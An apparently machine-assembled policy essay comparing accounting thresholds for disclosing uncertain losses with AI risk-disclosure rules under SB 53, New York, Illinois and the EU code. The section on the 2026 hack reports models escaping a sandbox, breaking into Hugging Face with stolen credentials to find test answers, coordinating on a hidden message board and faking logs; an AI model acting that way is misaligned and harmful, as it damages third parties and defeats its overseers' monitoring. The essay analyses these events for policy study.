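# Probability thresholds for disclosing AI risk: what the accounting record shows

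## How accounting decides which uncertain losses to record, disclose or leave out

A loss contingency is an existing situation that may turn out to have cost a company money, depending on future events. The standard example is a pending lawsuit, where the company has already acted but nobody yet knows whether a court will make it pay. Accountants can record such a loss, which reduces the company's reported profit. Otherwise, they can describe it only in the notes to the accounts or leave it out entirely. Since 1975, American companies have chosen among these options mainly by judging how likely the loss is.

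Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar choice. Suppose a developer's tests suggest some chance that a new model could help a user cause mass casualties, and more testing may or may not rule this out. How likely must the danger be before the developer has to tell a regulator or the public? Accountants have fifty years' experience with disclosure thresholds, the levels of likelihood, severity or evidence at which a duty to disclose begins. Most of what developers could learn from that experience is in the details of the thresholds, including the exceptions.

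### The American rule

In 1975, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting rules, issued Statement No. 5, which defines three levels of likelihood for uncertain losses. A loss is *probable* if the event that would confirm it is "likely to occur", *remote* if the chance of that event is "slight", and *reasonably possible* if the chance is in between. Companies now apply the statement as ASC 450-20, a section of the FASB's codified standards, and the FASB has kept the three definitions word for word. *AU Section 337B* (1975), an exhibit to the standards of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, reproduces the original wording.

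The FASB attached no percentages to these words, so practitioners have supplied their own. In *Loss Contingencies and Commitments*, the accounting firm Deloitte puts "probable" at 70% or more and reports that people use "remote" for 10% or less, though it says practice varies. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US-listed companies, wrote in 2011 that accountants read "probable" as somewhat above 50% for environmental liabilities.

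A company records a loss only if it is probable that the loss had already been incurred at the date of the accounts and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. If either condition is not met but a loss is at least reasonably possible, the company discloses the contingency instead. It must describe the contingency and either estimate the possible loss, as a figure or a range, or state that it cannot make an estimate. If the loss is remote, the company normally doesn't have to disclose it, though Deloitte adds that it must still consider whether leaving it out would make the accounts misleading. KPMG's *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025) presents the same sequence as a decision tree with three outcomes.

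A company that expects a loss but cannot estimate the amount must still disclose the loss, though it does not record it.

Often a company can estimate only a range for a loss. The FASB addressed this in a 1976 interpretation, issued a year after the original statement according to Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies*. If one figure in the range is a better estimate than the rest, the company records that figure. Otherwise, it records the minimum. In the FASB's worked example, a company expects a judgment of between $3 million and $9 million, and no amount is a better estimate than any other. It records $3 million and discloses that it could lose up to $6 million more. If $4 million were the best estimate, it would record $4 million and disclose a possible further loss of up to $5 million. KPMG points out that the recorded figure is not an expected value, so the company does not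 multiply the loss by its probability.

The FASB wrote a separate test for claims that nobody has made yet. Its example is a company that may have infringed a patent whose owner shows no sign of having noticed. The company must first judge whether the owner will probably bring a claim. If not, it need not record or disclose anything, even if it would lose badly at trial. If a claim is probable, the company then judges its chances of losing, and it must disclose the matter if there is a reasonable possibility of a loss.

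This test can have the odd result that a company must disclose a less likely loss but not a more likely one. Under Deloitte's percentages, a company that sees a 50% chance of a claim and a 90% chance of losing if one comes has a 45% overall chance of a loss, and it may say nothing. A company that sees a 75% chance of a claim and a 15% chance of losing it has an overall chance of about 11%, and it must disclose. The test lets a company stay silent when potential claimants don't know about the problem, which is when outsiders have no other way to learn of it.

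The FASB requires a company that has guaranteed someone else's debt to disclose the guarantee even if the chance of paying is remote. According to the accounting firm PwC, the company must disclose the maximum it could have to pay, without deducting money it might recover from collateral or other parties. If the guarantee has no upper limit, the company must say so, and if it cannot estimate the maximum, it must explain why.

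### The international rule

Companies in much of the world outside the United States follow the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The IASB's predecessor issued the relevant standard, IAS 37, in 1998, and the IASB adopted it in 2001 (IFRS Foundation, *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*, 2026). The current text is the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*.

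IAS 37 also uses the word "probable", but defines it as more likely than not. A company records a loss once the chance passes 50%, provided it can estimate the amount reliably, and the IASB expects that to be impossible only in "extremely rare" cases. At 50% or below, the company discloses the matter unless the chance of paying is remote, a word the IASB leaves undefined. The two systems therefore require disclosure from about the same probability but recording from different ones.

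The two standards also differ on amounts. When every point in a range is equally likely, a company under IAS 37 records the midpoint, while an American company records the minimum. A company with many similar obligations judges them as a class. The IASB's example is a seller of goods under warranty that expects 75% of the goods to have no defects, 20% to have minor ones and 5% to have major ones. Repairs would cost 1 million if every item had a minor defect and 4 million if every item had a major one. The seller records 20% of 1 million plus 5% of 4 million, or 400,000, although any single item will most likely cost it nothing. The class rule stops a company from calling each loss remote and leaving out the total when, across enough items, some loss is nearly certain.

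A company that publishes its own forecast of losing a case helps the other side. Above the Law's *Inside Straight* column (2011) described the fear that the opponent "would be energized" and the price of a settlement would soar. The IASB's IAS 37 lets a company withhold information in the extremely rare cases where publishing it would seriously prejudice its position in a dispute. The company must still disclose the general nature of the dispute, the fact that it has left something out, and the reason. ASC 450-20 has no matching exemption.

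Both likelihood tests look stable for now. In 2012 the FASB gave up an attempt to widen American disclosure. The IASB is revising IAS 37 and was still working through the proposals on November 18, 2026 (IFRS Foundation, 2026). But the changes in *Provisions—Targeted Improvements* (IFRS Foundation, 2026) concern when an obligation exists, which costs to count and how to discount them, and do not alter the likelihood test.

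### One lawsuit, tier by tier

Alder, a hypothetical manufacturer, sold a line of electric heaters. Customers sue after several house fires. If Alder loses, it expects to pay between $20 million and $60 million, with every amount in that range equally likely. The table uses Deloitte's percentages for the American tiers and, for simplicity, treats 10% as the limit of "remote" under both rules.

| What has happened | Alder's chance of losing | Under ASC 450-20 | Under IAS 37 |
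|---|---|---|---|
| Customers sue, but the evidence points to misuse | 5% | Nothing | Nothing |
| The judge admits an expert report blaming a faulty switch | 30% | Discloses the suit and the $20–60 million range | Discloses the suit and an estimate |
| A rival loses a similar case | 60% | Same disclosure, nothing recorded | Records $40 million |
| Emails show that managers knew about the switch | 80% | Records $20 million, discloses up to $40 million more | Keeps the $40 million |
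| Alder offers $30 million to settle and hears nothing back | 80%, now for at least $30 million | Records $30 million, discloses up to $30 million more | Records $45 million |
| A jury awards $50 million and Alder pays | Settled | Records the last $20 million | Records the last $5 million |

In Deloitte's reading, a company that offers to settle a claim creates a presumption that a loss is probable, and the amount offered becomes the low end of the estimated range of loss. Withdrawing the offer usually doesn't change this.

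If losing would cost Alder $40 million on average, its expected loss is $12 million at a 30% chance of losing and $24 million at 60%. The American accounts can stay the same even though the expected loss has doubled, because neither rule requires a company to publish its probability. A reader who sees only the note cannot tell a 15% chance of losing from a 65% one. Once the estimate rises past 70%, reported profit falls by $20 million all at once.

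Apart from the special rule for guarantees, a company does not have to disclose a less likely loss just because it would be larger. If the 5% case could have cost Alder $2 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million, far more than at any other stage. Alder could still treat the suit as remote and leave it out, unless the omission made the accounts misleading.

The tiers should at least give investors a warning before a company records a large loss. Scott Taub, then the SEC's deputy chief accountant, told a conference in 2004 that before a company records a large charge for a years-old event, it should already have described the matter and the amounts at stake. But he had noticed that companies often recorded a loss of zero until they announced a large settlement.

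### Carrying the terms over to AI

A dangerous-capability finding is a test result suggesting that a model could materially help cause severe harm. Testers might ask a model to correct errors in a procedure for growing a pathogen, or have it attack a practice computer network, and compare its results with what people manage without it. Such results are seldom conclusive, because a high score can overstate the danger if the test is easier than the real task, and a low score can understate it if the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do. A finding therefore always has some probability of being wrong, even if no one has estimated it.

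A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A developer might argue that a model cannot guide a novice through making a weapon, that filters would block most attempts if it could, and that staff would catch the rest in time. Some safety cases offer several independent defenses, any one of which would be enough, while others depend on every step being true. If an argument depends on four steps and the developer is 95% sure of each, independently of the others, it should be only about 81% sure of the whole argument. Failure can therefore be reasonably possible even when the developer is confident in every step.

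For AI risk, the finding corresponds to the loss contingency. The existing condition is the trained model and its abilities. The uncertainty is whether those abilities are enough for severe harm, which later tests or incidents may resolve. Telling a regulator or the public is the direct equivalent of disclosure. Recognition, the recording of a loss, has no exact equivalent. The closest is a developer's decision to treat a model as past a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Like recording a loss, that decision has an immediate downside for the company. Under the accounting pattern, a developer would have to disclose at a lower likelihood than the one at which it has to act.

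The accounting rule on estimates transfers well to AI risk. A company that faces a probable loss but cannot estimate its size must disclose the problem and state that it cannot estimate the loss. An AI developer may be in a similar position, believing that a model is probably dangerous but not knowing whether the harm would be ten deaths or ten thousand.

A safety case amounts to an argument that severe harm is remote, so a serious doubt about it can move that harm into the middle tier. Another FASB section, ASC 275, fits such doubts even better. It requires a company to disclose that an estimate could change in the near future if a change is at least reasonably possible and would be material, meaning important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. The requirement applies even if the estimate is the best one available. A developer under a similar duty would have to report that its safety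 case might not hold up in the next round of tests.

A company need not conclude that it will probably lose a lawsuit just because its lawyer cannot predict a win. Once a court has ruled against the company, however, Deloitte expects it to record the loss unless it has evidence strong enough to counterbalance the ruling, and doubts that it could call the loss remote. The same approach to AI would treat a thin safety case as a gap in the evidence rather than proof of danger. But after a test had shown a dangerous ability, the developer would need evidence against the result, not just a general suspicion that the test was unrealistic.

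A finding that only the developer knows about resembles a patent infringement that the patent's owner hasn't noticed. If lawmakers copied the test for unasserted claims, they would excuse silence in many of the cases where disclosure matters most. The guarantee rule is a better model for catastrophic harm because it requires disclosure of how large the loss could be, however unlikely. The IASB's exemption for prejudicial information would also be useful, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker. A developer could withhold those details and still state what kind of danger it found, that it is withholding details, and why.

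### Where the analogy is weak

The FASB and the IASB wrote these rules for readers interested in the company's finances, so harm to other people enters the accounts only if the company may have to pay for it. If a model helped someone start an epidemic and no court could trace the help back to its developer, the developer's expected loss could be close to zero despite the enormous harm. A copyright suit that endangers nobody could be the largest contingency in a developer's accounts. The difference between financial loss and harm to others also affects where to set the threshold. An investor can spread money over many companies and live with a 10% chance that one of them loses a lawsuit. People exposed to a 10% chance of a mass-casualty attack can't spread their risk that way, and few of them would call it remote.

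Accountants also require that the condition causing the loss already exist. In the FASB's example, a company with a fleet of vehicles may not record a loss for injuries those vehicles will cause in future, even if it can estimate them well. An insurer likewise may not record losses from future hurricanes. A hazard discovered in drugs or toys already on sale is different, because the company may already owe something to the buyers. A released model with a newly discovered dangerous ability resembles the toys, while an unreleased one is closer to the fleet, or to the factory in IAS 37 that may need smoke filters one day. The factory's owner can avoid that cost by running the plant differently, so it has no present obligation and records nothing. A developer can similarly avoid the harm by not releasing the model. Read literally, the accounting rules would therefore leave out findings made before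 release, when a warning could do the most good.

Finally, most lawsuits end in a win, loss or settlement that anyone can compare with what the company predicted. If a company labels a hundred suits remote and loses thirty of them, its labels were wrong. Statement No. 5 accordingly requires companies to consider, among other things, their experience in similar cases. Findings about AI rarely resolve like this. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 10%. Five years without a disaster are about 95% likely if the first is right and 59% likely if the second is, so they favor the lower estimate by only 1.6 to 1. An observer would learn even less than this suggests, because a developer that takes a finding seriously will add safeguards, which may be why nothing happened. A developer could call a danger remote, be wrong by a factor of ten, and go years without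 anyone being able to show it.

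## What triggers disclosure under today's AI laws and company policies

Today's AI laws require a developer to disclose risks when it releases a model, when a report is due, or after something has gone wrong. None sets a probability of harm at which the duty begins. Developers' own policies depend mostly on a model's capabilities, and they seldom specify how sure the developer must be that the model has them.

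### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first American state law written for frontier developers, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties to disclose risk apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

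SB 53 defines a *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
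- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in similar form without an AI model.

The legislature set numerical thresholds for severity but described likelihood only as "foreseeable" and "material", and it defined neither word. A developer might foresee an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance and argue that so small a risk is not material, while another might consider fifty deaths material at almost any probability. The FASB took nearly the opposite approach to lawsuits, defining three levels of likelihood and setting no dollar figure for the loss.

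The limit also applies to each "single incident" separately. If a model helped with forty attacks that killed two people each, eighty people would die, but none of the attacks would come near the limit. In accounting, the IASB's rule for warranties prevents this kind of omission by requiring a company to judge similar obligations as a class.

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Deployment triggers the report, so a developer can't skip it on the ground that the danger is remote. But using a model inside the company doesn't count as deployment, and neither does giving it to outsiders mainly for development or testing, so these uses don't require a transparency report, however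 dangerous the model is.

A large developer instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a confidential channel for these summaries and for incident reports. Both are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. From 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated information on incidents. SB 53 does not require a similar public report on the internal-use summaries.

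A frontier developer of any size must report a *critical safety incident* to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
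- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

Only the item on deception can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. This ban does not require disclosure, so a developer that starts to doubt its safety case a month after a release need not announce the doubt, though repeating its earlier assurance could then violate the ban.

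California lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The IASB's similar exemption for prejudicial information is limited to extremely rare cases, a restriction California does not impose.

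According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

### New York and Illinois

The bill that New York's legislature first passed required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If courts had read "probable" as accountants do, to mean likely, the law would have missed almost every catastrophe worth a warning, since few developers would release a model they thought likely to cause one.

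The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, dropped that wording. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead uses California's phrase "foreseeable and material," casualty and dollar figures, and four kinds of incident. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

New York did change the deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier, if it learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has. This threshold of evidence stops a developer from delaying the report until its investigation is complete. New York also requires summaries of the risk from internal use every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The reports are exempt from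 the state's public-records law. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The version the state senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) again uses California's definitions. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline that, as in New York, runs from the point of reasonable belief. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

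The yearly audit is new. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. The bill does not require a separate opinion on how dangerous the models are, so an audit could find a developer fully compliant even if its employees are worried about its models.

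### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission published a *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. The Commission can enforce the extra duties from August 2, 2026.

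A company that has signed the code sends the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time it puts the model on the market. The company must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. This requirement is closer to accounting practice than anything in the American laws, but the company may give the estimates in words and define its own risk tiers. It publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

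Under the code, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was the cause. This is a likelihood threshold, but it applies to whether the model caused a past harm, not to the chance of a future one.

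### What the companies' own policies require

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must include the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model is dangerous, but the state does not set those thresholds. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change.

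The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds for each of three risk areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model is *High* if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and *Critical* if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI publishes its test results with major releases and adds a description of the safeguards if the model is High, but crossing a threshold does not itself oblige the company to publish anything.

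The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. If a model reaches one of these levels and poses a material risk to public safety that safeguards have not reduced, the company aims to share information with the relevant government authorities, but the framework sets no deadline for doing so.

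Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy still has capability thresholds, such as the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making a chemical or biological weapon. But Anthropic also committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, stating how large it thinks the risks from its models are and why. Publication therefore no longer depends on a release or on a model crossing a threshold.

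A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but not how strong the evidence for that ability must be. None of the three policies gives a probability at which the threshold counts as crossed. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Under the same definition, one company might treat the threshold as crossed because it can't rule the ability out, while another might wait for proof.

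Vague wording now has legal consequences, because SB 53 makes a company's framework enforceable. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed this. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, reported that OpenAI called the relevant language in its framework ambiguous and said that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify it. The law gives developers some reason to write ambiguous thresholds, which are harder to violate than precise ones and let a company later choose the reading that suits it.

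The companies can also loosen their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, according to an index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, cited in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

The table compares the main duties. None of these texts states a probability as a number.

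| Duty | Trigger | Who is told | How fast | Wording on likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, transparency report | Release of a model above 10²⁶ operations | The public | By release | "Foreseeable and material" risk |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | Calendar | Cal OES, in confidence | Every three months, or the developer's own schedule | "Foreseeable and material" risk |
| SB 53, incident report | Event, nearly always with harm | Cal OES, in confidence | 15 days; 24 hours to an authority if lives are in imminent danger | For deception only: "materially increased" risk |
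| New York, incident report | Same events as SB 53 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Reasonable belief" that an incident occurred |
| Illinois, incident report | Same events as SB 53 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Reasonable belief" that an incident occurred |
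| EU code, model report | Release of a model with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | By release | Company estimates probability in its own terms |
| EU code, incident report | Event, with the deadline set by the type of harm | AI Office | 2 to 15 days | "Reasonable likelihood" that the model was the cause |
| Anthropic's policy | Calendar (capability triggers safeguards) | The public | Every three to six months | None |
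| OpenAI's policy | Major release (capability triggers safeguards) | The public | With the release | What a model "could" do |
| Google DeepMind's policy | Capability, plus a risk that safeguards have not reduced | Government authorities | No deadline | Material risk |

Computing power mostly determines which companies the laws cover. It does not tell a developer when a particular finding is serious enough to disclose.

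### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Their only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages from public sites. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, exploited it, and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, so they broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials.

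Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it without OpenAI's help and disclosed it on July 16. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later reported on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research nonprofits. The investigation found that about 1,200 AI agents had found a hidden message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack.

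At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES deputy director, told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Under the law's definition of an incident, loss of control counts only if it causes "death or bodily injury". OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt. The damage was far less than $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk had materialized, and nobody had stolen the models' weights.

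Deception was the remaining possibility. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the hack against each condition in that part of the definition. The models had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving OpenAI, or they might only have been using every available means to finish the task. When the two lawyers wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they did.

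Readers disagree about the condition on evaluations. KQED wrote that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the text supports them. The exclusion covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment.

In their view, the hardest condition to meet was that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Better hacking skills raise that risk somewhat, but so do most improvements in AI models, and an attack with limited financial damage is far less serious than fifty deaths.

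The investigators published their report in late August, after Snow had testified. They found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is much stronger evidence of deception than anything public in July. If the state applied the definition again today, the main obstacle to meeting it would probably be the requirement of increased catastrophic risk.

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the outcome, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every security breach. That is fair for ordinary breaches, because an office with few AI specialists could miss serious reports among trivial ones. Governor Newsom's office added that the law was meant to change as threats did. Cal OES might also have learned of the incident from a confidential summary of internal-use risk, if OpenAI had assessed that risk, but outsiders could not have checked.

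Arnold and Llerena argue that the bar is far too high for a duty that takes so little work, because a report needs only a date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. They also object that the law requires a developer to establish that a model deceived it and has become more dangerous before any report is due, although officials need a report to find out whether either is true. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that show a failure of safety measures.

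Their objection is convincing by the law's own standard. The legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that incident reports should keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety." Reports can't do that if the definition of an incident nearly always requires an injury. In accounting terms, the law requires companies to report losses but has no middle tier for incidents that make a loss reasonably possible. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference here. The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches requires no injury and fits the event much better.

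OpenAI disclosed the hack despite the gap, but it also decided how much outsiders could learn. According to Mission Local, the company limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, though it had noticed irregular behavior in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Reuters later tied OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. Anthropic and Meta disclosed unauthorized access by their own models only after OpenAI had done so.

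Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. OpenAI opposed that bill, but by August 2026 it was asking California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That month OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had paused some internal work on the model. SB 53 did not yet require a public report on Astra because the model was unreleased.

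### Where the laws stand in late 2026

On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations for a stronger law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists wider incident reporting, baseline state safety standards, state power to order an emergency shutdown, and independent testing during training, development and deployment. These are proposals, so SB 53's definition of an incident still applies. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

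Policy researchers mostly want to build on the existing laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and urges California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

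CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order against state AI laws. The order's two main tools, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, are lawsuits by the Justice Department and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and when Mission Local reported on the hack, the country still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. If the federal government adopts rules for reporting incidents, all three state laws let developers follow those instead, if they are at least roughly as strict.

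## What economic theory predicts a disclosure threshold will do

A duty to disclose changes what a company says only if the company would otherwise withhold something. In 1981, two economists described conditions under which companies would withhold nothing, even without a rule. Those conditions seldom hold in full, and the effect of a threshold depends on which ones fail.

### Why silence can reveal bad news

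Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards for free, but it may say as little as it likes. If it says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". Buyers also take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

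Economists call this unraveling, and it applies to companies too. Suppose companies are worth anything from $0 to $100 million, with every value equally likely, and each knows its own value. If they all stayed silent, investors would pay the average, $50 million, for each. Every company worth more than that would then disclose its value. The silent ones would now be worth $25 million on average, so those worth more than $25 million would disclose too, and so on until only worthless companies stayed silent. If AI developers were in this position, everyone would conclude from a missing test result that the result was bad.

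*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman facing a buyer who can tell when information is missing. In a variant where the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts, the salesman reports the most favorable ones. If a developer runs fifty safety tests and publishes the ten best scores, the lowest of which is 90 out of 100, a reader can infer that the other forty scored no more than 90, but not whether they scored 89 or 5.

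Grossman's result requires that the seller's statements be true, that checking them cost nothing, and that buyers know the seller has the relevant information. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk helps with the first condition. The second is much harder to meet, because repeating a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen takes specialists and access to the model, sometimes with its safeguards off.

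Buyers must also have a reason to pay less when a seller discloses nothing. People buying apples have one, but an AI developer's customers have less of one, because most victims of an AI catastrophe would be other people. A customer who wants help with computer security might even see a finding of dangerous hacking skill as a reason to buy. Regulators would therefore have to supply most of the skepticism that Grossman and Milgrom expected from buyers.

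### Why companies stay silent anyway

The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unraveling stops early if disclosure has a cost. Suppose disclosing costs each of the same companies $10 million. A company worth $20 million would keep $10 million after disclosing, which is also the average value of companies worth less than $20 million. It is therefore indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, and every company worth less stays silent. If disclosing costs $20 million, the cutoff rises to $40 million.

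Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarizes this result and Verrecchia's later finding that the cutoff falls as information becomes more precise, because withholding precise news hurts a company more. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often imprecise, so by this reasoning developers would volunteer fewer of their results. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, adds that the cost of disclosure may fall over time, which could explain why some companies publish late. A developer might wait until its rivals have caught up and the details are no longer worth protecting.

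Companies also withhold news that competitors couldn't use. Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist at Northwestern University, tried to explain why in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). One standard explanation is that outsiders can't tell a company that is hiding bad news from one that has no news. Jung and Kwon developed this idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) and also found that companies disclose only part of what they know.

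Suppose that disclosure is free but only half of the companies know their own value. The uninformed ones are worth $50 million on average and can't disclose anything, so silence doesn't necessarily mean that a company is hiding a low value. The silent companies, both informed and uninformed, are worth about $41 million on average. An informed company worth less than that gains by staying silent, so 41% of the informed companies do. If 90% of companies know their value, the cutoff drops to about $24 million.

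This economic model fits AI developers well, because outsiders seldom know which tests a developer has run on an unreleased model. When OpenAI noticed irregular behavior by its models in May 2026, nobody outside the company had reason to infer anything from its silence.

A regulator could require developers to publish a dated list of the tests they ran, without the results. A developer with a bad result would then find it harder to pretend that it had no result at all. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that the cutoff falls as investors become more likely to learn whether a company has received information. Reports due on fixed dates help for the same reason, since everyone knows that an assessment should exist.

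Penalties for concealment have a less regular effect. *Economic effects of litigation risk on corporate disclosure and innovation* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2023) presents a model in which lawyers sue only when investors have lost enough to make a case worthwhile. Suppose that silence makes a company look worth $41 million, lawyers sue only over losses above $20 million, and being caught costs the owner $30 million. An owner whose company is worth $30 million can hide this safely, because the investors' loss of $11 million is too small for a lawsuit. If the company is worth $15 million, the owner would gain $26 million by hiding it but lose $30 million in court, and so discloses. If it is worth only $5 million, the owner would gain $36 million, and so hides it despite the penalty.

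Schantl and Wagenhofer also found that the prospect of compensation makes investors pay more for silent companies, which encourages some owners to hide mildly bad news. This second effect matters less for AI, where most potential victims aren't investors. The first effect is a serious concern because California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is the same whether a developer hides a modest problem or one that would make it withdraw its best model, so the penalty deters least when the developer has the most to hide.

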